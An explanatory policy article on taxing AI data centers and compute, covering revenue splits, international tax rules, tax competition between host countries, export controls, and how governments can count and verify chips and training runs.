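Taxes on a data center's property, equipment and electricity stay the same whether the AI running in it makes a large profit or loses money. If AI becomes as profitable as its investors hope, governments will want a share of the profits, but the company that owns the machines may not be the one that earns them.

### Where $100 of AI revenue goes

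A software company that builds AI into its product pays a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer pays a cloud company to run the model, and the cloud company has already paid a chip maker for the hardware. *AI利润格局* (高), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives Barclays bank's estimates for two hypothetical developers. For every $100 of revenue, the first developer spends $35 on answering customers' requests and the second spends $41. The cloud company keeps about $12 of the $35 and $19 of the $41 as operating profit. The gap comes from a revenue-sharing deal between the second developer and its cloud partner.

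That leaves the cloud company with costs of $22 or $23. Bernstein estimates that GPUs account for 39 percent of building costs. If they account for the same share of the cloud company's costs, the chip maker receives about $9. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion, or 67 cents per dollar. At that rate, about $6 of the $9 would be profit. This estimate is rough because the cloud company also pays for electricity and staff.

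Much of Nvidia's profit looks like economic rent. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion for the quarter. Even if it had needed to spend three times that much to stay ahead, it would still have made $59 billion. Some of the profit is quasi-rent, though, because investors paid for years of research before anyone knew how much demand AI would create for its chips.

The developers' profits are smaller and less steady. Barclays estimates that they keep 50 to 65 percent or more of what customers pay for answers, but training new models costs them about 48 percent of their revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $17 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million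 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed compute it had bought on short-term deals, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. The short-term compute cost $5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

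OpenAI passed on even more of its revenue. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, relays figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, which therefore received more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

Renting out chips isn't always profitable either. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that cloud companies specializing in AI capture 28 percent of the industry's gross profit, before depreciation on their chips. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, one of these companies, CoreWeave, earned $3.66 billion in revenue in the third quarter but lost $709 million after paying $846 million in net interest. Without the interest, it would have made about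 $137 million. Most of the return on CoreWeave's machines goes to its lenders, wherever they are, and companies can largely deduct interest from taxable profit.

Customers gain when competition pushes prices down. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That money goes to firms that use the models, as higher profits, or to households, as lower prices.

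The company that owns the machines pays the tax on them. The taxable value includes Nvidia's markup, but Nvidia bears none of the tax unless it lowers its prices.

### A server can make a company taxable, but not by much

Most tax treaties follow a model by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under these treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. According to the OECD's commentary on its model, a server can be a permanent establishment, even with no staff, if the company has it at its own disposal in a fixed place and uses it for a core part of its business. But Britain doesn't count a server alone as a permanent establishment for online sales.

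Renting space on someone else's server usually doesn't give a company a taxable presence in the country where the server is. An American developer that runs its model in Amazon's Irish data centers will therefore often owe Ireland no tax on its profits from the model.

Even where a server counts as a taxable presence, the country can tax only the profit attributed to it. The OECD's method assigns profit mainly to the places where people make the important decisions, and few of those people work in data centers. Large companies usually put the data center in a local subsidiary that hosts machines for the rest of the group. The tax office then asks what an independent company would charge for hosting, which is usually the subsidiary's costs plus a small margin.

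Suppose the subsidiary spends $1 billion a year on its data center, including the wear on the chips, and adds an 8 percent markup. It reports a profit of $80 million, and the country collects $12 million at a 15 percent tax rate. The country collects the same $12 million whether the models running there earn the group $100 million or $10 billion, because the rest of the profit goes to whichever company in the group owns the models.

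A 110-megawatt site costs about $1 billion a year, by Epoch AI's figures. Loudoun's equipment tax would raise about $38 million a year from it, and the profit tax would raise as much only if the subsidiary's margin were about 25 percent. The group can also lower the profit tax by shrinking the subsidiary's costs. If another company in the group owns the chips and the subsidiary only runs the building, the subsidiary's costs might be $300 million and its tax $3.6 million, though the country could then argue that the chips are a permanent establishment.

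AI developers are starting to own more of their machines. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure, and is buying chips for some data centers that others operate. As the owner of those chips, it would pay any equipment tax on them itself, but it would also decide, subject to the tax office's approval, how much of its profit to attribute to them.

### What the global minimum tax changes

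In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that groups with at least €750 million in yearly revenue should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country. Suppose a group pays 5 percent on $1 billion of profit that it books in a low-tax country. That country can collect the other 10 percent, which is $100 million. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the $100 million, half in proportion to the number of employees the group has in each and half in proportion to its tangible assets there, such as buildings and machines.

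Only this last rule gives a country more revenue for hosting machines. A country with a tenth of the group's tangible assets and almost none of its employees would get about $5 million of the $100 million. In January 2026 the countries behind the agreement exempted groups with American parents from this rule and every other charge except the one by the country where they book the profits. The United States instead taxes these groups under its own rules, at 12.6 percent on most profits of foreign subsidiaries, with a credit for 90 percent of foreign taxes, and at about 14 percent on many profits from sales to foreign customers. Nvidia, the largest cloud companies and most of the leading model developers are American, so the exemption covers most of the profits in the chain.

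The minimum tax also favors owners of expensive equipment, because in 2026 a group can exclude profit equal to 7.4 percent of the value of its buildings and machines in a country. If the hosting subsidiary owns $2 billion of them, it can exclude $148 million, which is more than its $80 million profit. The host country could then charge it nothing, and no other country could collect the minimum tax instead.

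This may protect tax breaks such as Lithuania's. *European Direct Taxation of AI Data Mining Centres, or the Lack Thereof* (Ilieva, 2025), written for the tax research organization IBFD, reports that companies in Lithuania's free economic zones, including data centers, can pay no profit tax for ten years and half the normal rate for another six. Ilieva found no EU-wide tax aimed at data centers as of August 2025. The EU sets minimum electricity taxes but lets member states charge businesses less.

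Nordic countries have been withdrawing those discounts. Sweden ended its reduced electricity tax for data centers in 2023, and by 2025 they paid 4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in tax. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would owe about €35 million, more than three times the profit tax in the example above. Finland proposed in April 2025 to raise its rate for data centers from 0.05 to 2.24 cents.

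### Do the profits actually move?

The case for taxing machines usually assumes that AI's profits can move and its machines can't. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (Cui, 2023) challenges the first assumption. Cui, a law professor, argues that it makes sense to call something mobile only if it has to be in one place or another. Money and machines fit this description, but intellectual property doesn't, because companies can use a patent or trademark in every country at once. A drug company doesn't take its patent out of France to sell in Japan. It can move only the legal right to the income, because tax law lets it assign that right to a subsidiary elsewhere, and governments could change that law.

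Model weights fit Cui's description well, since a developer can run copies in ten countries at once. But each copy needs chips, and a chip can only be in one place at a time, so countries have to compete for chips. On this view, this makes chips a worse thing to tax than the income from the model. If France taxed part of what developers earn from French customers, a developer could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers.

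Cui also argues that there is little evidence of countries cutting taxes to compete for productive investment. American states, however, do compete for data centers.

An OECD plan to rewrite the rules stalled without American support. It would have let the countries where a very large company's customers are tax 25 percent of its profit above a 10 percent margin. Applied to Nvidia's operating profit for the latest quarter, the formula gives about $16 billion of taxable profit. It gives none for Anthropic, which had an operating loss.

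### Taxing AI where people use it

The customer's country can also tax the sale instead of the profit. Economists call this a destination-based tax, and it doesn't depend on where the servers are or where the company books its income.

The EU already requires foreign companies that sell digital services to households to collect value-added tax at the rate of the customer's country, between 17 and 27 percent. A German whose chatbot subscription is €20 a month before tax pays another €3.80. Businesses can usually claim the tax back, so it falls on final use, as Diamond and Mirrlees recommend. But it taxes spending, so the €3.80 is the same whether the developer makes or loses money on the subscription. If the customer canceled a newspaper to pay for the chatbot, the government may gain little revenue.

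A digital services tax takes a share of the revenue a large online company earns from a country's users. France introduced one in 2019 at 3 percent and Britain in 2020 at 2 percent. Both were designed mainly for businesses such as search, advertising and online marketplaces, not AI models. Digital services taxes fall mostly on American companies, and the United States threatened tariffs on countries that have them. Canada dropped its own in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due.

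*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper by Oxford researchers, proposes a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and developers bill for. At a 10 percent rate, if a household used $1 of tokens, the developer would owe 10 cents to the household's country. Business use and developers below a certain revenue would be exempt.

Irwin and colleagues expect developers to underreport tokens, so they would make cloud companies check the numbers in up to three steps:

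- compare the developer's count with the cloud company's own logs;
- if that fails, charge a standard amount for that type of model, a method they take from Norway's oil taxes;
- if that fails too, give auditors full access to the model.

They acknowledge that nobody can yet do the first two reliably. But a percentage tax hardly needs them, because the tax office can calculate it from the customer's bill. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and subscriptions have a price too. Token counts matter if the tax is a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues sometimes seem to mean a tax of this kind, as when they argue that it would raise the same amount after a model became twice as efficient. A percentage tax would raise less if the developer passed the savings on through lower prices.

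Bundling is a harder problem. If an office suite with an AI assistant costs $30 a month, someone has to decide how much of the $30 is for AI. Faivre and Cen raise a similar difficulty about deciding how much electricity is used for AI, since a search engine's results can later help train a model.

The exemption for business use also conflicts with one of the paper's aims, to stop the tax system from favoring AI over human workers. A company that replaces its call center staff with AI is a business customer, so it would pay no tax. The exemption also mostly removes the risk, described in the paper, that companies would run open models on their own machines to avoid the tax. Ending the exemption would bring back that risk and tax an input to production.

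The table compares these taxes for a data center that costs $1 billion a year to run and supports $2 billion of AI sales, a ratio close to Anthropic's in the second quarter. In this example, households account for $600 million of the sales and businesses for the rest.

| Tax | Yearly revenue | Who collects it | How companies can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% profit tax on the hosting subsidiary | $12 million | Host country | Lower the margin; let another company own the chips |
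| Loudoun's equipment tax | $38 million | Host county | Put the next chips elsewhere |
| Virginia's electricity tax | $11 million | Host state | Run the work at another site |
| 20% value-added tax on household use | $120 million | Users' countries | Understate sales in countries that can't check |
| 10% token tax on household use | $60 million | Users' countries | Bundle AI with other services |
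| 3% digital services tax on all sales | $60 million | Users' countries | Argue that the service isn't covered |

A country that uses AI but hosts no data centers gets no revenue from a tax on data centers. If its households made 1 percent of the purchases in this example, value-added tax would bring it $1.2 million. Irwin and colleagues count revenue for countries where AI is used as one of the token tax's two main advantages, because most advanced chips are in a few rich countries. But a small country's tax is unlikely to lower the price a developer charges worldwide, so its own users would probably pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI. The host country has a separate claim to revenue, since its residents live with the data centers' noise and their demand for power and water.

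None of the taxes on use specifically targets profits far above the normal return, such as Nvidia's. Faivre and Cen mention a bill by Senator Sanders that would instead have large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock into a public fund. A government that owns shares benefits from the profits wherever the company books them. A country with no large AI companies of its own would find this much harder to arrange.

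## Can one country tax compute if others do not?

A government that taxes AI hardware has to consider what other governments charge, because companies can install new hardware elsewhere. When American states lose projects, they usually lose them to other American states, while national governments lose them to other countries. National governments have fewer competitors, because many countries lack the power supply for large projects and the United States already hosts most of the world's AI compute.

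### Why governments undercut each other

The standard model of tax competition comes from the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski (1986). It has many identical towns and a fixed amount of capital, which goes wherever it earns the most after tax. Residents can't move, and the towns tax capital to pay for schools and roads. When one town raises its tax, some capital moves to other towns and raises wages and revenue there. Each town considers its own loss but not its neighbors' gain, so they all set their taxes too low and would be better off raising them together.

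The result holds only if the towns have no better tax. A town that could charge residents a flat fee would leave capital untaxed and lose nothing. Some economists welcome tax competition because it limits governments that would waste the money.

Suppose two countries have 20 gigawatts of data centers between them, and each can set a yearly tax of either $200 million or $150 million per gigawatt. If both charge the same, nothing moves. If each starts with 10 gigawatts and one charges less, 4 gigawatts move to it. If country A starts with 15 gigawatts and country B with 5, only 3 gigawatts move to the country that charges less, because B has fewer sites to offer if it undercuts A and fewer data centers to lose if A undercuts it. The table shows yearly revenue in billions of dollars.

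| A charges | B charges | Same size: A collects | Same size: B collects | A larger: A collects | A larger: B collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| $200 million | $150 million | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| $150 million | $200 million | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| $150 million | $150 million | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Two countries of the same size both end up charging $150 million, because each collects more that way whatever the other does. If one country is larger, it collects more by charging $200 million, even though the smaller one undercuts it. The smaller country charges $150 million and collects more than it would if both charged $200 million.

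### Why large hosts can charge more

Sam Bucovetsky and John Wilson each showed in 1991 that the smaller country generally sets the lower tax. If the world's total compute is fixed and every country responds to costs in the same way, a tax lowers the return on compute worldwide by the tax multiplied by the taxing country's share of compute. A $100 tax per chip in a country with 72 percent of the world's compute lowers the return by $72, so using a chip there costs only $28 more. In a country with 2 percent, the same tax makes using a chip cost $98 more.

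Shortages of chip packaging keep the total number of chips roughly fixed for now. Once manufacturers can adjust their output, they will make fewer chips rather than accept a lower return, and the cost of using a chip in the taxing country will rise by closer to the full $100.

A host can also set a higher tax if it has something companies can't get elsewhere. Firms in a cluster earn extra income from being close to suppliers, skilled workers and one another, which economists call an agglomeration rent. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman argued in 2004 that a country with an established industrial cluster can keep a higher tax than its rivals without losing the industry. Loudoun County's data centers are a small example. AI training sites gain less from clustering, since developers put many of them in rural Texas, so America's advantage probably comes more from its electricity, investors, customers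 and access to chips.

### Where the compute is

Estimates of national shares differ because researchers count different things.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI clusters in 2025 | About 75% | 14% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | No figure |
| AI compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | Over 70%, counting only five companies | Just over 5% |

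The first row comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The second comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and is based on customs records and Chinese chip production. The third is also an Epoch AI estimate, reported by the Taiwanese site Yam News. The last comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The two rows use different methods, so the drop from 75 to 72 percent doesn't mean that the American share fell. The 78 percent for the latest chips suggests it is rising. China's figures are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

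That leaves less than a fifth for every other country. The European Union had under 5 percent in 2025.

### Could the United States set a tax alone?

America's large share doesn't guarantee that the next data center will be built there. The Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues compares a 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries. The United States ranks second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well.

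A tax can cost almost as much as that delay. In the same model, 5 percent more revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. By the same ratio, a 3 percent tax on receipts, the rate Michel assumed for Senator Wyden's plan, would reduce the value by about 5.1 percent, or roughly $510 million. If operators couldn't raise their prices, the tax would erase most or all of the American lead over those three countries.

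Finland could take a few large data center projects that left the United States to avoid a compute tax, but nowhere near the whole industry. Its entire electricity use averages about 10 gigawatts, a third of what American AI data centers may need by late 2027, and its power would become scarcer and more expensive as projects arrived. An American tax would also raise the world price of compute, so customers would bear part of the tax.

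Other countries will have more capacity to host data centers in time. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold in the past year will always make up about 60 percent of total computing power. A country that had 75 percent of all compute and began to attract only 50 percent of new chips would fall to 60 percent of the total after a year. The decline would be delayed by about two years because data centers take time to build.

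The United States could therefore probably charge a tax of a few percent of receipts for several years and keep most of its industry, though it would lose some projects. A heavier tax would be riskier, because its effect would depend on how quickly other countries can connect power. Building American projects faster would reduce that risk, since in the model a nine-month speedup puts the United States ahead of the UAE.

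### What the rivals offer

**The Gulf states** can build data centers quickly. The UAE leads the Carnegie ranking because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Gulf leaders also want AI for military strength and influence, according to the Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, so they have reasons to accept low tax revenue. But the war with Iran raised the price of war insurance nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover by one estimate. In the model, even a short war that delays projects by six months leaves a UAE site worth 1.7 percent less than an American one.

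American companies are unlikely to move much AI work to China to avoid a tax, because China lacks chips. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its government can override local opposition. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

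ITIF considers Brazil and Mexico the newest hotspots for investment, and it opposes a compute tax partly because it expects companies to build there instead. Brazil gets most of its electricity from renewable sources. In September 2025 its government decreed Redata, a program that suspended federal taxes on data center equipment for companies that used clean power and reserved some capacity for Brazilian customers. The decree needed approval from Brazil's Congress to stay in force. Mexico is close to American customers, but its main data center cluster, in the state of Querétaro, is short of water and grid capacity.

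The Nordic countries offer data centers a cool climate and fairly clean power. In theory, small countries like these should compete hardest on tax, but Finland has been withdrawing its tax breaks. A reduced electricity tax rate for data centers, which cost about €47 million a year, ended in June 2026. In September the government also dropped a planned replacement worth €30 million a year. Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026) reports that the finance minister, Riikka Purra, considered the replacement unnecessary because Finland's appeal didn't depend on tax subsidies. Finland has dozens of data centers under construction and around 100 more planned, and residents worry about electricity prices.

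### Closing the exits

A country with a large share of AI companies or chip makers can try to stop firms from escaping its tax.

Export controls are the strongest of these tools. The United States requires licenses to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule under which the largest American cloud companies could get broad permission to ship chips abroad only if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Though not designed to protect a tax, the rule would have done so by limiting how much compute these companies could move abroad. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

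The leverage extends to governments that want their own computing. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that no national project outside China is likely to be fully independent of American technology in the near term. Some chips still reach China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling is less of a problem for a tax, because a large cloud company has little reason to risk prosecution to save a few percent.

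The law limits how far a president can turn export controls into a tax. Congress authorized the controls for national security and foreign policy, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, Washington allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, up to a million by the estimate in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It got around the limits by putting a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips that enter the United States before going abroad. The tariff doesn't apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Finland.

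A country can also tax its own companies on all their compute, wherever it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so an American tax on their worldwide capacity would remove most of their reason to move it abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) found in *AI supply chain country report* that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Switzerland could therefore reach more of the industry by taxing its firms, and Vietnam by taxing sites on its territory.

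TaxProf Blog cites China's new 20 percent income tax on offshore trusts as evidence that governments can tax mobile capital. But a company could avoid a tax on American data center owners by renting capacity from a foreign owner, so the tax would have to cover rented compute too. Even then, foreign AI companies would not pay it.

A country could also charge AI services at the border, much as the EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. If a German company used a model running in Brazil, Germany would collect roughly what it would have collected on a German data center. But a chatbot's answers don't pass through customs, and someone would have to estimate how much computing each one took. For most of the time since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. A token tax or value-added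 tax on the final sale is simpler and has much the same effect.

### President Trump's threat

The United States has already threatened to penalize companies that build elsewhere. In September 2026, President Trump wrote that he was "not happy" with Google's plan for a large data center in Finland and wanted the company to reconsider. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reports that he said Google planned to build there because it found American permits too difficult.

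Trump went further at a White House news conference on November 20, saying that companies could build data centers in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He also said that China would otherwise take all the data centers and that a proposed site in Finland would not go ahead, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He had not yet discussed the tax with his officials.

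Trump gave no rate, start date or legal basis for the tax. Congress holds the power to tax, and he didn't say whether he would ask for its approval (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had used for tariffs doesn't authorize them, so he is unlikely to use that law for this tax. Tariffs under other laws apply to imports, and a data center in Finland isn't an import. The administration could stop a project without a tax by refusing export licenses for its chips, but it would need a national security or foreign policy reason to refuse them to Finland, a NATO ally.

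Five stocks fell after the announcement, according to *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas* (Ehsan, 2026). By early December there was no sign of a bill or an order.

The proposal would tax only the foreign sites. Combined with a tax at home, it could stop companies from building abroad to escape the domestic tax. On its own, it would mainly raise the cost of serving foreign customers, since companies need sites abroad for low latency, reliability, and compliance with data residency rules. Bragg also reports that American voters favored limiting data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026. At the same news conference, Trump encouraged communities to bargain with the developers, who "have plenty of money." A penalty on building abroad would strengthen those communities' bargaining position, and a company that found both options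 too expensive would build less.

### Could governments agree on a floor?

The global minimum tax on profits is the best precedent. It discourages undercutting because, if a government taxes a large multinational group below the agreed 15 percent, another government may collect the difference. Ireland, which had charged 12.5 percent for two decades, raised the rate for large groups to 15 percent in 2024. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one in 2025.

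The United States, the agreement's largest member, objected to the rules being applied to its companies. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that did so, and American groups received an exemption in January 2026. The agreement has also had an exclusion for buildings and machines from the start, which lets countries keep competing for data centers with very low taxes.

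An agreement on a minimum compute tax would need fewer members, since the United States and a dozen other host countries would cover most of the world's capacity outside China. The difficulty is that the small country in the payoff table collects $1.2 billion by undercutting and $1.0 billion under an agreement. The large country gains $0.6 billion from the agreement, so it could pay the small one to join. It could also offer chips instead of money. A Gulf state that needs American export licenses might accept a minimum tax in return for a reliable supply.

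Poorer countries may be the hardest to persuade to tax compute. They can now catch up by equipping underused workers with imported machines, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. A country that wants growth would then have to attract capital for its own sake, and a low tax is one of the few things it can offer. Trammell and Patel also argue that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme.

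Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a coalition of democracies that would fast-track one another's projects and share safety standards. They don't propose a common tax, but they advise governments against subsidizing data centers and suggest faster permits for developers that make tax commitments. If several host countries did this, they would compete for data centers through faster permits instead of lower taxes.

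Cheating on an agreement would also be easier to detect than cheating on the minimum tax, because chips are easier to count than profits. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the customs records that Epoch AI uses already show roughly where the chips go.

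## What can a government see and control at a data center?

A minimum tax among host countries would depend on counting chips, and so would many plans for overseeing how companies develop AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Compute is easier to oversee than AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, which are information that anyone with a copy can use. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw megawatts, so officials can find them. Officials can also count the chips and stop someone from getting any. The supply depends on very few firms: Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

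Sastry and colleagues wrote that a government could use oversight of computing power to learn who is developing which AI systems, steer chips toward some users and away from others, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. They also warned that such powers could invade privacy and put too much control in a few hands, and they advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

A few companies own most of the world's compute, and Google alone holds roughly a quarter, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also found that a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined.

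Officials can estimate from the outside how much computing a data center could do, but they need records from inside to learn what it did.

### Registers of large sites

A register would list each large data center's owner, location and capacity. The EU has had something similar since 2024, when owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment began reporting their floor area, energy use and water use to a European database. Four of Nvidia's current racks draw about 500 kilowatts. The database is meant to help save energy, and owners don't have to report what the computers are working on.

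President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations (additions or multiplications) per second. That is about 40,000 of the GB200 chips in Nvidia's current racks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct.

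A government that knows a site's capacity can at least calculate the most computation that could happen there. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the campus could do at most 8 × 10^27 operations in a year. That ceiling rules out very little, because it is far above the thresholds in current laws, which are 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

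### Reporting training runs

Those laws require developers to report or publish information about models that took more than a set amount of computing to train. The amount is

chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a developer might get 40 percent of their top speed. At that rate, a GB200 chip does about 10^15 operations per second. The table assumes 72 chips per rack and 2 kilowatts per chip, as the Abilene estimate implies.

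| Chips | Racks | Power | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 18 | 3 MW | 89 | 890 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 20 MW | 12 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 1,389 | 200 MW | 1.2 | 12 |

With H100 chips, the previous generation, each run would take about two and a half times as long.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in late 2023, when only the largest models came near it. A company with 18 racks, which cost about $54 million, can now reach it in three months. Those racks would fit in a corner of an ordinary data center, where nobody outside would notice them. As chips improve, the fixed threshold covers more companies, and each of them becomes harder to spot.

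The reporting threshold lets officials know that a large model exists and who made it. But the number of operations used in training doesn't directly measure a model's ability, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method can make a stronger model, stay below the threshold and report nothing. Officials also have to rely on the developer's own count of operations unless someone can check the logs.

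### Asking cloud companies about their customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and the largest of these companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. A cloud company could work out from its bills that a customer who rented 10,000 GB200 chips for 12 days had probably passed 10^25 operations. It could also cut that customer off more quickly than any other method described here would allow. Irwin and colleagues, whose token tax relies on cloud companies as auditors, draw on a 2024 paper by Heim and others that describes these companies as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

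The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

These checks can't provide independent evidence about a company that trains models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a developer that is also the cloud company, but that company would be reporting on itself. Google is both, and it has a quarter of the world's AI compute.

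### Checking where chips are

A government that restricts where chips can go, as the United States does, wants to know whether they stayed there. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

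100 × *t* kilometers away.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometers, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. Its owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. Cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually closer than the limit. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in a device near the server. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it over the network.

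Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that customers could install to verify their chips' location. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips.

Interest in location checks for chips has grown since American lawmakers learned that chips had reached China through the company Megaspeed. At hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. A location check can run every hour, including on days when no one visits to count the chips.

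### Satellites and power meters

Outsiders can monitor a large data center without permission. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips at Abilene, for example, draws on satellite images taken on known dates. Analysts can see how many buildings are finished and how much cooling equipment is on and around them. Cooling has to match the heat the machines give off, so it indicates how much power they use and roughly how many chips there are.

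Satellite monitoring works well for 200-megawatt campuses but badly for 3-megawatt clusters inside buildings with other uses. Satellites also can't identify a chip's model, so an analyst who wrongly assumes the chips are the newest generation could overestimate computing power severalfold.

Power companies have better data, because they know a site's demand from minute to minute. The pattern can hint at what the chips are doing. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use swings up and down. Power use is steadier when the chips are answering customers' requests. In 2025, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described the swings from training as a danger to the grid and proposed smoothing them with software, batteries and changes to the chips. If data centers adopt these fixes widely, the most useful sign of training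 will fade even if no operator is trying to hide it.

A power reading cannot confirm that a developer has paused training. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It could have used the chips to serve customers or run experiments instead, so a meter might have shown no change.

### Inspectors

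Inspectors inside a building can count racks, compare serial numbers with sales records and see how the machines connect. To find out what the chips have been doing, they need the chips to record it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock.

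Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a hidden run uses a share *f* of the chips and inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A three-month run of 10^25 operations would use about 1.3 percent of the 100,000 chips at Abilene. Checking 230 chips at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time. That estimate assumes that the owner has declared every chip and that nobody can forge a snapshot.

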